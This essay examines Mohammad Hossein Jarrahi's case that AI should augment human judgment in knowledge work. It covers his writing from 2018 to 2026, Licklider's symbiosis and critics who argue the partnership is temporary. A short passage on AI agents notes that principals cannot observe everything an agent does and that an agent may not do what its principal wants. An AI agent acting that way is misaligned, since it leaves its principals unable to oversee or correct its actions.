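# Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi's case that AI will augment human judgment, not replace it

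## Jarrahi and his 2018 argument about people, AI and decisions

Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi is a professor of information science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). His best-known idea is human-AI symbiosis, his term for people and AI making up for each other's weaknesses and improving together over time. He trained in the sociotechnical tradition, whose researchers study a technology together with the organisation that uses it. According to *An Unexpected Colleague*, a UNC profile (LaFaro, 2024), he compares these researchers to surgeons when he explains the field to students: bioengineers know best how an artificial heart works, but a surgeon has to fit it into a body. He has worked on AI since 2017, according to an alumni profile by the Syracuse iSchool, where he took his doctorate.

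Jarrahi's argument concerns knowledge work, which relies mainly on expertise and thinking, such as law, medicine, consulting or programming. Automation means AI does a task with little or no human involvement. Augmentation means a person stays involved and AI makes that person more effective. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, distinguish the two by who makes the decision. An automated system may inform a person of what it has decided, whereas under augmentation the person remains responsible for deciding. They reserve the word "collaboration" for a sustained back-and-forth in which each side adjusts to the other. Jarrahi's idea of augmentation includes this too.

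The case for augmentation depends on complementarity, the idea that people and AI have different strengths and so can do better together than either can alone. To get that benefit, people still have to know when to rely on the machine and when to overrule it.

### Three difficulties of organisational decisions

Jarrahi (2018) set out the argument in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, which the management journal *Business Horizons* published and named the best article of the year. He was responding to a "growing fear that smart machines will soon replace many humans" in decision making. He starts by distinguishing two ways of deciding. In analytical decision making, people or machines collect information and work through it by reason and logic. Intuitive decision making draws on imagination, creativity and gut instinct. AI excels at analysis, and Jarrahi treats intuition as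 a human strength.

This distinction would favour AI if organisations faced only analytical problems. Jarrahi's case therefore depends heavily on his next two claims, that organisational decisions typically involve complexity, uncertainty and equivocality, and that better analysis deals well only with complexity.

Complexity means a large number of variables. AI can process far more data than a person can, but people choose where to look for it. Irons and colleagues, who cite Jarrahi on the value of AI support for complex tasks, argue that the more complex a task is, the less it suits full automation. Automated systems cope badly with interdependent parts and changes midway, and people find the systems' errors harder to spot. On that view, even complexity is a reason to pair people with AI. But the study they cite for the brittleness of automated systems dates from 2009, so it is a poor guide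 to current ones.

Uncertainty arises when a decision offers many alternatives and the outcomes are hard to foresee. Irons and colleagues say that decision makers may lack information about the problem or the available actions, or they may not understand how the situation works and how their actions would affect it. AI can gather missing information, but more information may not help someone who has misunderstood the situation. In such cases, experienced people use rules of thumb and past cases to reach a good enough answer. This is roughly what Jarrahi means when he credits people with "a more holistic, intuitive approach".

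Equivocality arises when the parties involved interpret a situation in conflicting ways, so more data does not settle what to do. People can negotiate, build consensus and rally support, while AI has the smaller role of analysing the parties' sentiments and offering alternative interpretations. Jarrahi is most confident on this point. In a sentence LaFaro quotes, he writes that the role of human intuition in dealing with uncertainty, "and especially equivocality of decision-making, remains unquestionable".

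LaFaro illustrates uncertainty with a company that must choose between two corporate investors. One is a startup that can offer little money up front but would leave the company free to pursue new ideas. The other is an established corporation that would pay more and has specific requirements for the next three years. An AI system can compare the data on both and pick the one that looks more logical. The owners will try to get to know the people they would be working with and think about how those relationships would affect their goals. The AI's comparison leaves out what they learn this way, because it is not in the data.

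Suppose instead that there are two hundred candidate investors, each offering different terms. The problem is then one of complexity, and software can narrow the field much faster than the owners can. Now suppose that there are two candidates again, but one owner wants to develop new ideas and the other wants to grow quickly and sell. They could agree on every figure in both offers and still rank the offers differently. A better forecast would not help, because they don't disagree about the forecast. Software might draft a compromise and even do much of the mediating, but only the owners can agree to it. This is equivocality, and it gives people a role in the decision even if they are no more skilled than the machine.

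LaFaro writes that combining both methods will lead to a better outcome than either one. The investor example doesn't establish that, since the owners might take a liking to the wrong people. LaFaro does cite a study of lymph-node images in which doctors and AI together made fewer errors than either alone, but those errors could be counted because a diagnosis has a right answer, which the choice of an investor usually lacks.

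Intuition also helps only under certain conditions. *Intuition as Emergence*, a paper on intuition in psychology, philosophy and organisational science, quotes an argument that novices should leave both structured and unstructured tasks to AI, because they cannot supplement or correct what it computes, and that experts should leave it the structured ones. By this argument, intuition adds something only when experienced people handle unstructured tasks. Owners who have dealt with many investors have that experience, but first-time founders may not.

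### Routine work in the 2019 article

Jarrahi's argument does not require keeping a person in every task. A year later he published *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence*, which takes its title and framework from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Zuboff, a business scholar who studied computerised workplaces firsthand, distinguished two uses of information technology. To automate is to turn a task into an explicit procedure that a computer carries out. To "informate" is to use the information that the same system generates to show workers and managers how the whole operation runs. A firm can do either without the other. In the financial institutions Zuboff observed, staff who depended on a system that kept the banking procedures hidden in it were likely to become less informed about the logic of their own business.

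Jarrahi applies both terms to AI. He argues that "rote tasks should be the first frontier for AI automation" because people seldom learn anything from doing them. In his example, deep learning models sort claims and estimate repair costs for insurance adjusters, who keep their jobs but no longer have to scan every photograph by hand.

He also accepted that automation was spreading to tasks that had once required highly skilled workers, and that machine learning could pick up aspects of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. This concession makes the 2018 argument somewhat harder to defend, because much of an expert's intuition is tacit knowledge. If machines can learn part of it from examples, the boundary between analytical and intuitive work can shift.

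Jarrahi opposed full automation as a goal. He called fully automated systems in organisations "both implausible and unlikely" and told managers to informate instead. Part of his case concerns what machines could do. He borrows a distinction between prediction and judgment from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. A model may predict that a customer will leave, but someone has to weigh the costs and benefits of acting on that prediction in context, sometimes without a precedent and often using common sense. In law, he wrote, AI could find and organise precedents but could not develop a winning strategy for the case. He added that most systems worked only in narrow domains and needed large numbers of training examples. That was a fair account of machine learning in 2019, but it does not describe the general-purpose tools that Irons and colleagues found in use across the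 service sector five years later, so this part of his case cannot simply be applied to them.

The rest of his case concerns how automation affects workers. Those who passively follow a system's directions develop what he calls cognitive complacency and lose skills. Those who see only small fragments of a job lose the broader view they need for harder work. Better models do not remove these risks and may worsen them, since people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

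His remedy was to have workers help interpret AI results, using an "intelligent interface layer". This layer would help the AI system learn what decision makers need, and help them learn how the system draws its inferences and what it can do. Mutual learning has since become central to his definition. In *Designing for human-AI symbiosis* (2026), Jarrahi describes an arrangement in which "humans and AI develop complementary capabilities over time".

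### What he took from Licklider, and what he changed

The word "symbiosis" comes from J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider wanted people and computers to depend on each other in a similar way. He excluded systems in which the machine merely extends the operator's arm or eye, and systems in which engineers try to automate everything and leave people to do whatever they could not feasibly automate.

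Licklider based his division of labour partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but it suggested a plan in which computers would do the clerical work between decisions, while people would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle unlikely situations that nobody had written a program for.

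Jarrahi kept Licklider's premise that a partnership between people and computers is valuable because the two differ, but he applied it to a different setting. Licklider had in mind mainly a scientist or engineer with a technical problem, or a commander directing a battle. Jarrahi writes about organisations, where several people share a decision and may want different things. Licklider's scheme has no real counterpart to equivocality. The division of labour had also changed. Licklider expected computers to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, but by 2019 Jarrahi was listing pattern recognition among the things AI does better than people, with medical diagnosis as a promising area for it.

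He also joined two traditions, symbiosis and augmentation. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, contrasts Licklider, who saw the computer as a colleague, with the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw it as a tool for augmenting human intellect. Jarrahi puts symbiosis in his title and, in the abstract, likens his premise to "intelligence augmentation". The two ideas are compatible as long as a computer that works as a colleague depends on people as much as one used as a tool.

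Licklider did not expect the symbiosis of people and machines to last. He found it "entirely possible" that machines would one day outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he conceded that they would dominate in the distant future. Symbiosis would fill "a fairly long interim", and people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

Jarrahi's version has no such end date. In the 2018 abstract he wrote cautiously that people "can still offer" what AI lacks. In 2019 he went further, arguing that "no matter how smart AI algorithms grow," they are unlikely to match people at the parts of knowledge work that are hard to codify. In support he pointed to a record of failed forecasts. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years.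 Simon was wrong, and it is reasonable to discount confident dates. The failed forecasts are weaker evidence against Licklider, who guessed that symbiosis would last 15 years but added that it might last 10 or 500.

### A description and a norm

In the abstract of his 2018 article, Jarrahi makes a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that AI extends human thinking where decisions are complex, while people still do better under uncertainty and equivocality. The normative claim is that designers should build AI systems "with the intention of augmenting, not replacing, human contributions". Evidence about performance could refute the descriptive claim but not, on its own, the normative one, which is about what people ought to do.

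Jarrahi connects the description and the norm by writing that his premise "mirrors" the idea of intelligence augmentation, which notes a resemblance without inferring one from the other. Deriving the norm from the description requires a further premise, for instance that organisations ought to arrange their work to reach the best decisions. With that premise the norm follows, but only while the description is true. If AI alone came to decide better under uncertainty, the same premise would imply that organisations ought to replace the person.

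Even if the description is accurate, employers may not follow the norm. Irons and colleagues note that where quality matters less, relying on an automated system for speed or scale may be a suitable trade-off. An insurer with a million small claims might accept slightly worse decisions at a fraction of the cost, even if its adjusters would decide every claim better.

The norm could rest on other grounds given in the 2019 article, including the loss of skill, workers' morale and the need for someone to answer for a decision. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists among AI's weaknesses that it "cannot bear responsibility", and greater accuracy would not by itself change that. These are reasons to keep people involved even where AI decides better alone. Acting on them in those cases would make decisions worse, and an organisation would have to decide how much worse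 it could accept. This trade-off does not arise in Jarrahi's 2018 description, because there people and AI together decide better than AI alone.

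## How he applies the argument to generative AI and agents

In 2019 Jarrahi was writing about systems that mostly worked in narrow domains. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or code on request, into ordinary office work such as drafting letters, summarising reports and writing programs. Early in 2023 Jarrahi, Lutz and colleagues accepted in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Future of Work* that AI might take on knowledge-intensive tasks that only people had done before. But they argued that its real effect appears in daily work, not in the lab, because that effect depends on the data, rules and habits of the organisation that uses it.

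Jarrahi still concludes that AI should augment people. He now gives five main reasons, which concern tacit knowledge, unusual cases, conflicting interests, accountability and learning. Some are about what AI could do, and others are about which tasks organisations should give it.

### Tacit knowledge and unusual cases

AI models learn from what people have recorded, and people never record much of what they know how to do. An experienced lawyer may sense that a client is leaving something out without being able to say what gave it away. A model trained on documents cannot learn that clue if nobody writes it down. Jarrahi, Davoudi and Haeri (2022) made a similar point about medicine in *The key to an effective AI-powered digital pathology*, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples, and their overall view of a case is often tacit. A model can learn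 to match the labels experts put on slides without learning the know-how behind them.

Know-how can leave traces, though, even when the person who has it cannot explain it. Jarrahi conceded in 2019 that machine learning could pick up some of this know-how, and one of his recent examples is a customer-support system that learned from a firm's best employees. So this reason is strongest for work that leaves few records, such as sounding out a nervous client in person, and it weakens as organisations record more.

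AI can also mishandle unusual cases. Jarrahi gives the example of a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications and has a person review the refusals. The model processes ordinary applications quickly, and the reviewer looks for people whose circumstances it has misjudged, such as an applicant whose income fell during an illness and who has since gone back to work.

Whether the review helps the bank depends on what the reviewer knows. Suppose the model refuses 200 applicants, of whom 20 would have repaid. The reviewer finds 15 of those 20 but also approves 10 people who later default. If a default costs the bank five times what a good loan earns, the review gains the earnings of 15 good loans and loses the equivalent of 50. The bank would break even if she approved only three defaulters along with the 15. She is much more likely to manage that if she can telephone an employer or ask about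 the illness than if she rereads the form the model has already processed.

The arrangement also catches only mistaken refusals. Nobody reviews the applicants the model approves, so the bank still bears the losses from mistaken approvals. That may be acceptable if the aim is to protect people from unfair refusals, but then the bank is pursuing something besides its own profit.

### Conflicting interests and accountability

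The bank's records show who repaid but contain little about how a refusal affected the applicant. A model that learns from them will tend to serve the lender's goal, and Jarrahi argues that someone therefore has to balance the interests of lender and applicant. Shareholders and applicants may disagree about how many extra defaults the bank should accept to turn away fewer people who would have repaid. Jarrahi called this kind of disagreement equivocality in his 2018 article.

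In his 2026 essay *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*, Jarrahi adds that when an organisation brings AI into a process with several parties, those with less power or visibility tend to be harmed by poor design while others benefit. Keeping a person in the process does not solve this by itself. The loan officer also works for the bank and may share the biases in its data. The argument supports giving someone the authority to weigh the applicants' interests, which goes further than having an employee check the refusals.

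Someone must also answer for the decision and persuade others to accept it. A refused applicant may want reasons and a person to complain to. In pathology, Jarrahi and colleagues object to "end-to-end" systems, which return a diagnosis from an image of a tissue slide without the reasoning behind it. Tools meant to explain such a system often produce explanations doctors cannot use, such as numerical weights for how much each feature of the image mattered.

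The alternative they describe is a system for grading meningioma, the most common tumour that starts in the brain. A meningioma can qualify as grade 2, the middle grade, in any of four ways:

- The tumour has invaded the brain.
- The pathologist counts more than three dividing cells in ten high-power microscope fields.
- The tissue has at least three of five listed features, such as unusually crowded cells.
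- The tumour belongs to one of certain subtypes.

The AI searches the slide for these criteria and shows the pathologist what it finds. She confirms or rejects each finding, and the system uses her answers to improve. She then makes the final diagnosis based on the findings and the patient's history. If a colleague asks why the tumour is grade 2, she can point to the dividing cells.

This is a good design for accountability, because the system works with criteria that pathologists already use. But the article gives no figures comparing the system's accuracy with that of an end-to-end system, so a hospital could not tell from it whether the explanations come with extra errors.

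Better AI may reduce the problem of explanation, but it would not settle who is responsible. In a note to their 2023 article, Jarrahi and colleagues disclosed that they had used ChatGPT to summarise arguments and accepted full responsibility for the content. They would still have been responsible if ChatGPT had done more of the writing.

### What people and AI learn from each other

Jarrahi's remaining reason is that an organisation that cuts staff for efficiency loses what its people and AI could have learned from each other. If the bank in the loan example dismisses its loan officers and always follows the model's refusals, it never finds out which of those applicants would have repaid. When an officer overrules a refusal and the customer repays, the bank has evidence that the model was wrong about that kind of case. The officer may also learn from the model if its predictions reflect a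 pattern she had missed.

The lender could recover some of the first kind of learning without the staff it dismissed, by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse and seeing who repays. It would have more trouble replacing the second kind, because the staff did that learning themselves.

Better AI would weaken some of these reasons more than others. Tacit knowledge and unusual cases are mainly reasons to think AI could not do the whole job. If a model had all the loan officer's information and judged the refusals better than she does, neither would be a reason to keep her. Accountability is about what a bank should hand over, however accurate the model is. Conflicting interests involve both what AI can do and what it should be allowed to do, since it could work out a compromise but would have no authority to impose it.

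Learning is also mostly a reason why people should do a task, even if AI could do it. An organisation may sensibly leave the task to them so that they learn from it, just as a teacher sets problems whose answers are already known. But this reason holds only if the organisation will go on needing what they learn, which depends partly on what AI will be able to do later.

### Skills and early use of ChatGPT

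Jarrahi turned the argument into practical advice in *What Will Working with AI Really Require?* (2023), a *Harvard Business Review* article with Kelly Monahan and Paul Leonardi. They distinguish competitive skills, which give either people or AI an advantage over the other, from cooperative skills, which help the two work together. Organisations will want both kinds of skill from their employees and their AI systems. The pathology system's ability to present findings in a doctor's own terms would count as a cooperative skill.

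Jarrahi and his co-authors list emotional intelligence, holistic and strategic thinking, creativity, critical thinking and ethical thinking as abilities unique to people, according to the UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Beyond the AI Hype*. To work well with AI, people also need AI literacy, skill with data and "algorithmic communication", roughly the ability to tell a system what they need and understand its reply. Jarrahi and his co-authors expected most knowledge workers to be "augmented in partnership with machines", not "automated out of a job", as quoted in the Kenan Institute's *Harvard Business Review* notice (2023).

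Jarrahi was also studying how knowledge workers used ChatGPT. According to LaFaro, participants kept digital diaries of their use at work, including the problems and opportunities they met, and the researchers then interviewed them about their entries. A diary can catch small uses that people would forget by the time of an interview, although it includes only what they notice and choose to report. LaFaro does not give the number of participants.

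In the early findings, many participants, including lawyers and programmers, used ChatGPT to proofread, generate ideas and do basic synthesis of information, and they had to keep verifying the results. Jarrahi concluded that a knowledge worker still had to fit the advice, text or code into a larger organisational process. When he used ChatGPT on his own writing, it improved the structure but sometimes deleted important points or added nonsense.

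The findings support his claim that people were checking and adapting the output in early 2024. They fit less well with the list of uniquely human skills, because participants were already asking ChatGPT for ideas. Creativity also includes picking the good ideas, which people still had to do. But if that is the human contribution, it is narrower than the word "creativity" suggests.

In 2025, Jarrahi and three co-authors published an article on generative AI and information practices in knowledge work. Doyle (2025), in *The Rise of the Knowledge Sculptor*, draws on it to describe a worker who refines prompts, catches errors and supplies context. In Doyle's own example, a video for an academic conference, Google's Gemini first proposed a conventional presentation and produced something livelier only after Doyle asked. Doyle credits human curiosity for the difference. That is one person's account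 of one project, and a fuller first request might have had the same result. Still, Gemini had no information about Doyle's wish to depart from the usual format until Doyle supplied it.

### Disaugmentation

In *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*, which the technology company Kyndryl published in June 2026, Jarrahi argues that collaboration between people and AI is not enough. He points to legal briefs that cited fictional cases, scientific reviews that summarised fabricated studies and consulting reports with made-up references. He blames these on collaboration that produces work quickly without making it trustworthy. A critic could use the same cases against him, since each time a professional was involved and failed to catch the error. His answer is that employers have to redesign the work, because adding AI to a job does not make the person doing it a good judge of the output.

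Jarrahi uses the term disaugmentation for the slow loss of judgment, expertise and discretion when an organisation adds AI without redesigning the work around it. Junior consultants, for example, learn to polish what AI has written but never learn to build an argument. Customer-service staff follow suggested replies and do not learn to handle complex cases.

The loss can look like progress at first. Output becomes faster and cheaper, and quarterly figures do not show that fewer employees can question the AI, train their successors or take over when the system fails. By the time managers notice, they may have too few skilled people left to fix the problem. Doyle quotes a web developer who said in an online discussion that AI made some tasks "5x faster", but who feared that their "coding muscle" was "degrading". A forum post cannot show how common this is, and Jarrahi does not measure it either,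 but his essay explains how disaugmentation could happen and why the usual measures would miss it.

He proposes three shifts. The first is for organisations to use AI to build their employees' capabilities as well as to automate their tasks. They should reserve some tasks for people, so that employees develop the judgment they will need in five years. On other tasks, people and AI should work separately on the same problem and then compare answers, as radiologists and an AI system did in a Swedish breast-screening trial. A bank could have its loan officers assess some applications before they see the model's output. It would pay twice for the same assessment, but it would learn where the officers' assessments differ from the model's, and new officers would get practice.

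The next shift is from oversight to reciprocal learning. Jarrahi criticises the idea of a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person checks or approves what an AI system does. He still considers this useful for accountability and controlling risk, but too narrow because it treats people as reviewers, approvers or handlers of exceptions. A person in that role may defer to the AI too readily, as recruiters have done with software that screens CVs. Others reject good advice after seeing the system make a mistake. Jarrahi thinks people learn when to trust a system by correcting it and learning from it over time.

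His own loan example falls short of this standard. The reviewer handles exceptions, but nothing ensures that her decisions improve the model or that she learns whether they were right. To meet it, the bank would have to track the loans she approved, tell her how they turned out and use the results to retrain the model. Jarrahi's language has also changed. The 2022 pathology article recommended a "pathologist-in-the-loop" approach, although its pathologist was already teaching the system as well as checking it. So he is criticizing the limited role that "in the loop" has come to suggest, and he still wants people involved.

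The last shift is from separate AI projects to planning across the whole organisation. A change that saves time in one department may cause trouble in another, which will be missed if each project's savings are measured alone. Jarrahi accepts that speed and cost matter, but he objects to making speed, savings or headcount cuts the goal. He tells executives to ask whether a design will make the organisation, and the people and partners it affects, more capable in a year's time. They would have to measure decision quality, skill development and whether the organisation is becoming more dependent on AI.

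His evidence that leaders are receptive comes from Kyndryl's own survey. 31 per cent of leaders said they were deploying AI to create capabilities that neither people nor AI could create separately, and 8 per cent said they were doing so to cut headcount. Leaders have reasons to prefer the first answer, whatever they plan to do. Only 22 per cent reported redesigning workflows to make AI a collaborative partner. That figure is more informative because it concerns something the organisation has done, and it suggests that most have not yet met Jarrahi's condition for avoiding disaugmentation. Kyndryl sells technology services to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that they have more work to do.

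### AI agents as delegates

Planning across an organisation becomes harder when AI takes actions itself. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, for instance by retrieving records, sending messages and updating accounts. *Rethinking AI Agents* (2025), an article by Jarrahi and the management scholar Paavo Ritala in *California Management Review*, applies the principal-agent framework from economics to such systems. In this framework, a principal delegates work to an agent but usually cannot observe everything the agent does, and the agent may not do quite what the principal wants.

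Treating an AI agent as a delegate means its authority comes from the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose the bank replaces its screening model with an agent that collects an applicant's documents, asks follow-up questions and sends out the decision. Someone at the bank must decide which loans the agent may approve, when it must refer a case to a person and who will examine its record. People then set the terms on which the agent acts instead of checking individual results. For a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, this works better than asking a person to approve each one.

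The framework also makes clear that the agent serves the bank, its principal, rather than the applicant. An agent that follows its instructions perfectly may therefore still treat applicants badly. The comparison with human delegates is limited because an employer can pay a human agent a bonus for good work or sue for misconduct, while an AI agent has no salary or licence to lose. This leaves the principal with more of the responsibility and fewer of the usual ways to influence the agent.

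### How the argument changed after 2018

In 2018 Jarrahi based his argument mainly on what people could do and AI could not. The 2022 pathology article partly takes the same approach. Jarrahi and colleagues call human experts "still irreplaceable" and write that AI "in current forms" lacks a pathologist's clinical intelligence. But they also complain that end-to-end systems leave few opportunities for mutual learning, which would be a loss even if the systems were accurate. In his 2025 talk, *Shaping the Future of Work*, Jarrahi urged researchers to move beyond "the automation and augmentation narrative" and study how people and AI influence each other. By 2026 he warned mainly about the expertise that organisations lose when they hand work over to AI.

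Only the emphasis has changed. In the 2026 essay, Jarrahi still credits people with contextual judgment, ethical reasoning and tacit knowledge, and he warned about complacency and loss of skill as early as 2019. But with the newer emphasis, progress in AI is less likely to undermine his case. Someone who accepts that a model writes better reports than a junior consultant can still ask how the firm will train its next senior consultants, though that question matters only if the firm will still need them.

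## The case that the partnership is temporary

Licklider expected machines to outgrow the partnership eventually, and several people now argue that this is happening or soon will. Most of these critics dispute the general view that people and AI do best together and do not name Jarrahi, so he has had little occasion to reply directly.

### The centaur phase in software

The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that software engineering was already in its "centaur phase". Chess players use "centaur" to mean a person and a computer playing as a team.

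In Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, a transcript of the interview, Amodei describes how engineers' work changes. At first, a model does part of an engineer's job, which makes the engineer more productive. Later, models do everything engineers used to do, and the engineers supervise them. Eventually, the models work alone. Demand for engineers may rise during the centaur phase, he says, but "the period may be very brief".

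Amodei was less definite about other work. He expects AI's abilities to advance faster than its use, because a large bank, for example, needs time to adopt a new system. Douthat pointed out that hospitals still hire radiologists, although AI has been good at reading scans for some time. Amodei answered that patients may not want a machine to diagnose their cancer, whereas callers don't much like talking to human customer-service staff. By this reasoning, some partnerships would last because people like dealing with people. That differs from Jarrahi's reasons, since a radiologist kept for the patient's comfort need not improve the diagnosis.

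By May, Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports him saying that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. But a firm whose staff produce ten times as much needs the same number of people only if it can sell ten times as much. If AI does 99 per cent of the job, sales have to grow a hundredfold, and at 100 per cent people have no work left to expand. Amodei's account therefore describes the centaur phase but gives no reason for it to last. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption".

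Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind because of the evidence, or that talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging. Amodei also has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells AI for writing software, and customers will pay more for it if they expect it to do an engineer's whole job soon. Anthropic was still in the centaur phase in October, when Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention was limiting what its AI agents could produce.

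### What happened in chess

Amodei's precedent is chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a computer before moving. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed teams and any kind of consultation within the time limit. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won one against a field that included grandmasters. That year the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, with computer help, also played a match lasting many months against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. He won two games and drew a third.

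For some years, a person with a computer could beat the best machine. The amateurs' victory suggests that the person's skill lay mostly in managing computers. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of centaur chess on a personal website, strong centaur players made their engines (chess programs) examine particular lines of play more deeply than they would have by default, and guided them through endgames that needed long-term planning. Both techniques made up for engine faults that programmers later reduced.

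There is no reliable date for the end of this period. In the transcript, Amodei calls it an era "15 or 20 years long", which would put its end between 2013 and 2018 if it began with Kasparov's first event. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports him as saying the era was 15 to 20 years ago, which describes when it happened rather than how long it lasted. Others think it lasted barely a decade.

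Chess engines now play far better than any unaided person, but it is much less certain when the best human helper stopped adding anything to an engine's play. A proper test would match an engine against the same engine with a human helper, on equal hardware, over many games and in successive years. Freestyle tournaments could not provide that test because the entrants brought different programs and computers. Strong engines also draw so often that a small human contribution would be hard to detect.

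It is also unclear how much chess tells us about other work. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) passed on the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years. A commenter objected that it is hard to generalise from games with limited options and full information. Amodei made a related point in his interview, saying that extra intelligence keeps improving play up to a very high level in chess and Go, while the real world has "a lot of limiters", such as the need to run experiments and comply with the law.

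These limiters protect human work less than they might seem to. A clinical trial takes years whether a person or an AI system designed the drug, so the delay is no reason to have a person design it. A more important difference is that chess has a fixed goal, while a company's owners may disagree about what they want and a programmer's client may not yet know. Chess is therefore a good guide to work with an agreed measure of success, but a poor guide when there is what Jarrahi calls equivocality.

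### The shrinking list

The chess story illustrates a general argument:

1. Any list of what people do better than AI describes AI at one date.
2. AI keeps improving, including at things on the list.
3. So the list gets shorter.

Pattern recognition went from being a human strength to an AI strength between Licklider's paper and Jarrahi's 2019 article. Jarrahi resists the idea that the same will happen with the parts of knowledge work that are hard to codify.

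The lawyer Richard Susskind and his son, the economist Daniel Susskind, had already given a reason to doubt this in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). They use the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that a machine can match experts only by copying how experts think. If that assumption is wrong, AI's lack of intuition doesn't show that it will make worse decisions. Deep Blue won at chess by searching an enormous number of moves, without anything like a grandmaster's feel for a position. An AI system that found patterns in thousands of earlier deals might likewise judge investors better than experienced owners do, even without any gut instinct about people.

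The Susskinds' point is a serious problem for Jarrahi's 2018 claim about uncertainty, which relied on human intuition, and his 2019 concession about tacit knowledge already partly agreed with them. His best reply is that their point is about results, which people can compare only after agreeing on what counts as a good one. When the owners want different things, no result is best for all of them. Jarrahi's distinction between equivocality and uncertainty supports this reply, although he did not present it as an answer to the Susskinds. The distinction protects a narrower range of human work than he claimed in 2018.

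The argument also does not show that the partnership will end. The list can keep getting shorter without becoming empty, and what remains may be enough to keep people busy. To conclude that the partnership will end, a critic must also show that nothing an organisation needs will stay on the list and that the organisation will have no other reason to keep a person involved. Jarrahi has in effect denied the second claim by arguing that people must answer for decisions and keep their expertise.

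### How fast AI and organisations change

In 2019 Jarrahi supported his view by citing failed forecasts of full automation, such as Herbert Simon's. More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, a reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

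Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

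Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a more accurate survey, whose median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Still, Todd's scoring removes most of the reassurance Jarrahi drew from Simon's mistake, because it shows that forecasters can be wrong in either direction and that lately most have underestimated AI progress.

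The forecasts were wrong mainly about what AI can do. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer an explanation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than those abilities will. Kapoor and Narayanan set out their general view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

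Kapoor and colleagues criticise technological determinists, among whom they count many AI chief executives, for ignoring these bottlenecks. They also criticise the opposite group, who treat existing professions and processes as fixed and insist that technology must fit around them. In drug development, for example, someone may correctly point out that clinical trials will hold up drugs discovered with AI. Kapoor and colleagues think the next step is to ask whether testing itself could be faster.

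Jarrahi is closer to them than to either group, because he wants organisations to redesign work around AI. But the bottlenecks only partly support his case. If a hospital takes ten years to reorganise, its staff will work alongside AI for that long, whether or not they improve its decisions. Amodei also expects adoption to lag behind what AI can do, so he disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues mostly about how long the lag will be. A long lag would give organisations time to decide which human contributions to keep.

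### Can a firm keep augmentation separate from automation?

Two other objections would apply even if AI never overtook people. The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski made one of them in a 2021 *Academy of Management Review* article on what they call the automation-augmentation paradox. They were responding to three business books that advised firms to prioritize augmentation. They argue that managers cannot neatly separate automation from augmentation, because each leads to the other over time and across tasks. A firm that pursues only one can get caught in a cycle that harms both the firm and society.

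Jarrahi's loan example shows how the partnership could prove temporary. Suppose the reviewer rightly reverses 300 of the model's refusals in the first year, and the bank uses the outcomes to retrain the model. The next year she finds 100 mistaken refusals, and the year after that 30. Eventually her corrections earn the bank less than her salary. She has taught the model most of what she knew about these cases, though the bank never set out to replace her. If a recession then changes which borrowers can repay, the bank will need a reviewer again, but it will already have let its reviewers go.

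The bank reached this point by following Jarrahi's advice, which is a difficulty for his case. He wants people to correct AI systems and the systems to learn from the corrections, but the better the systems learn, the less there is to correct.

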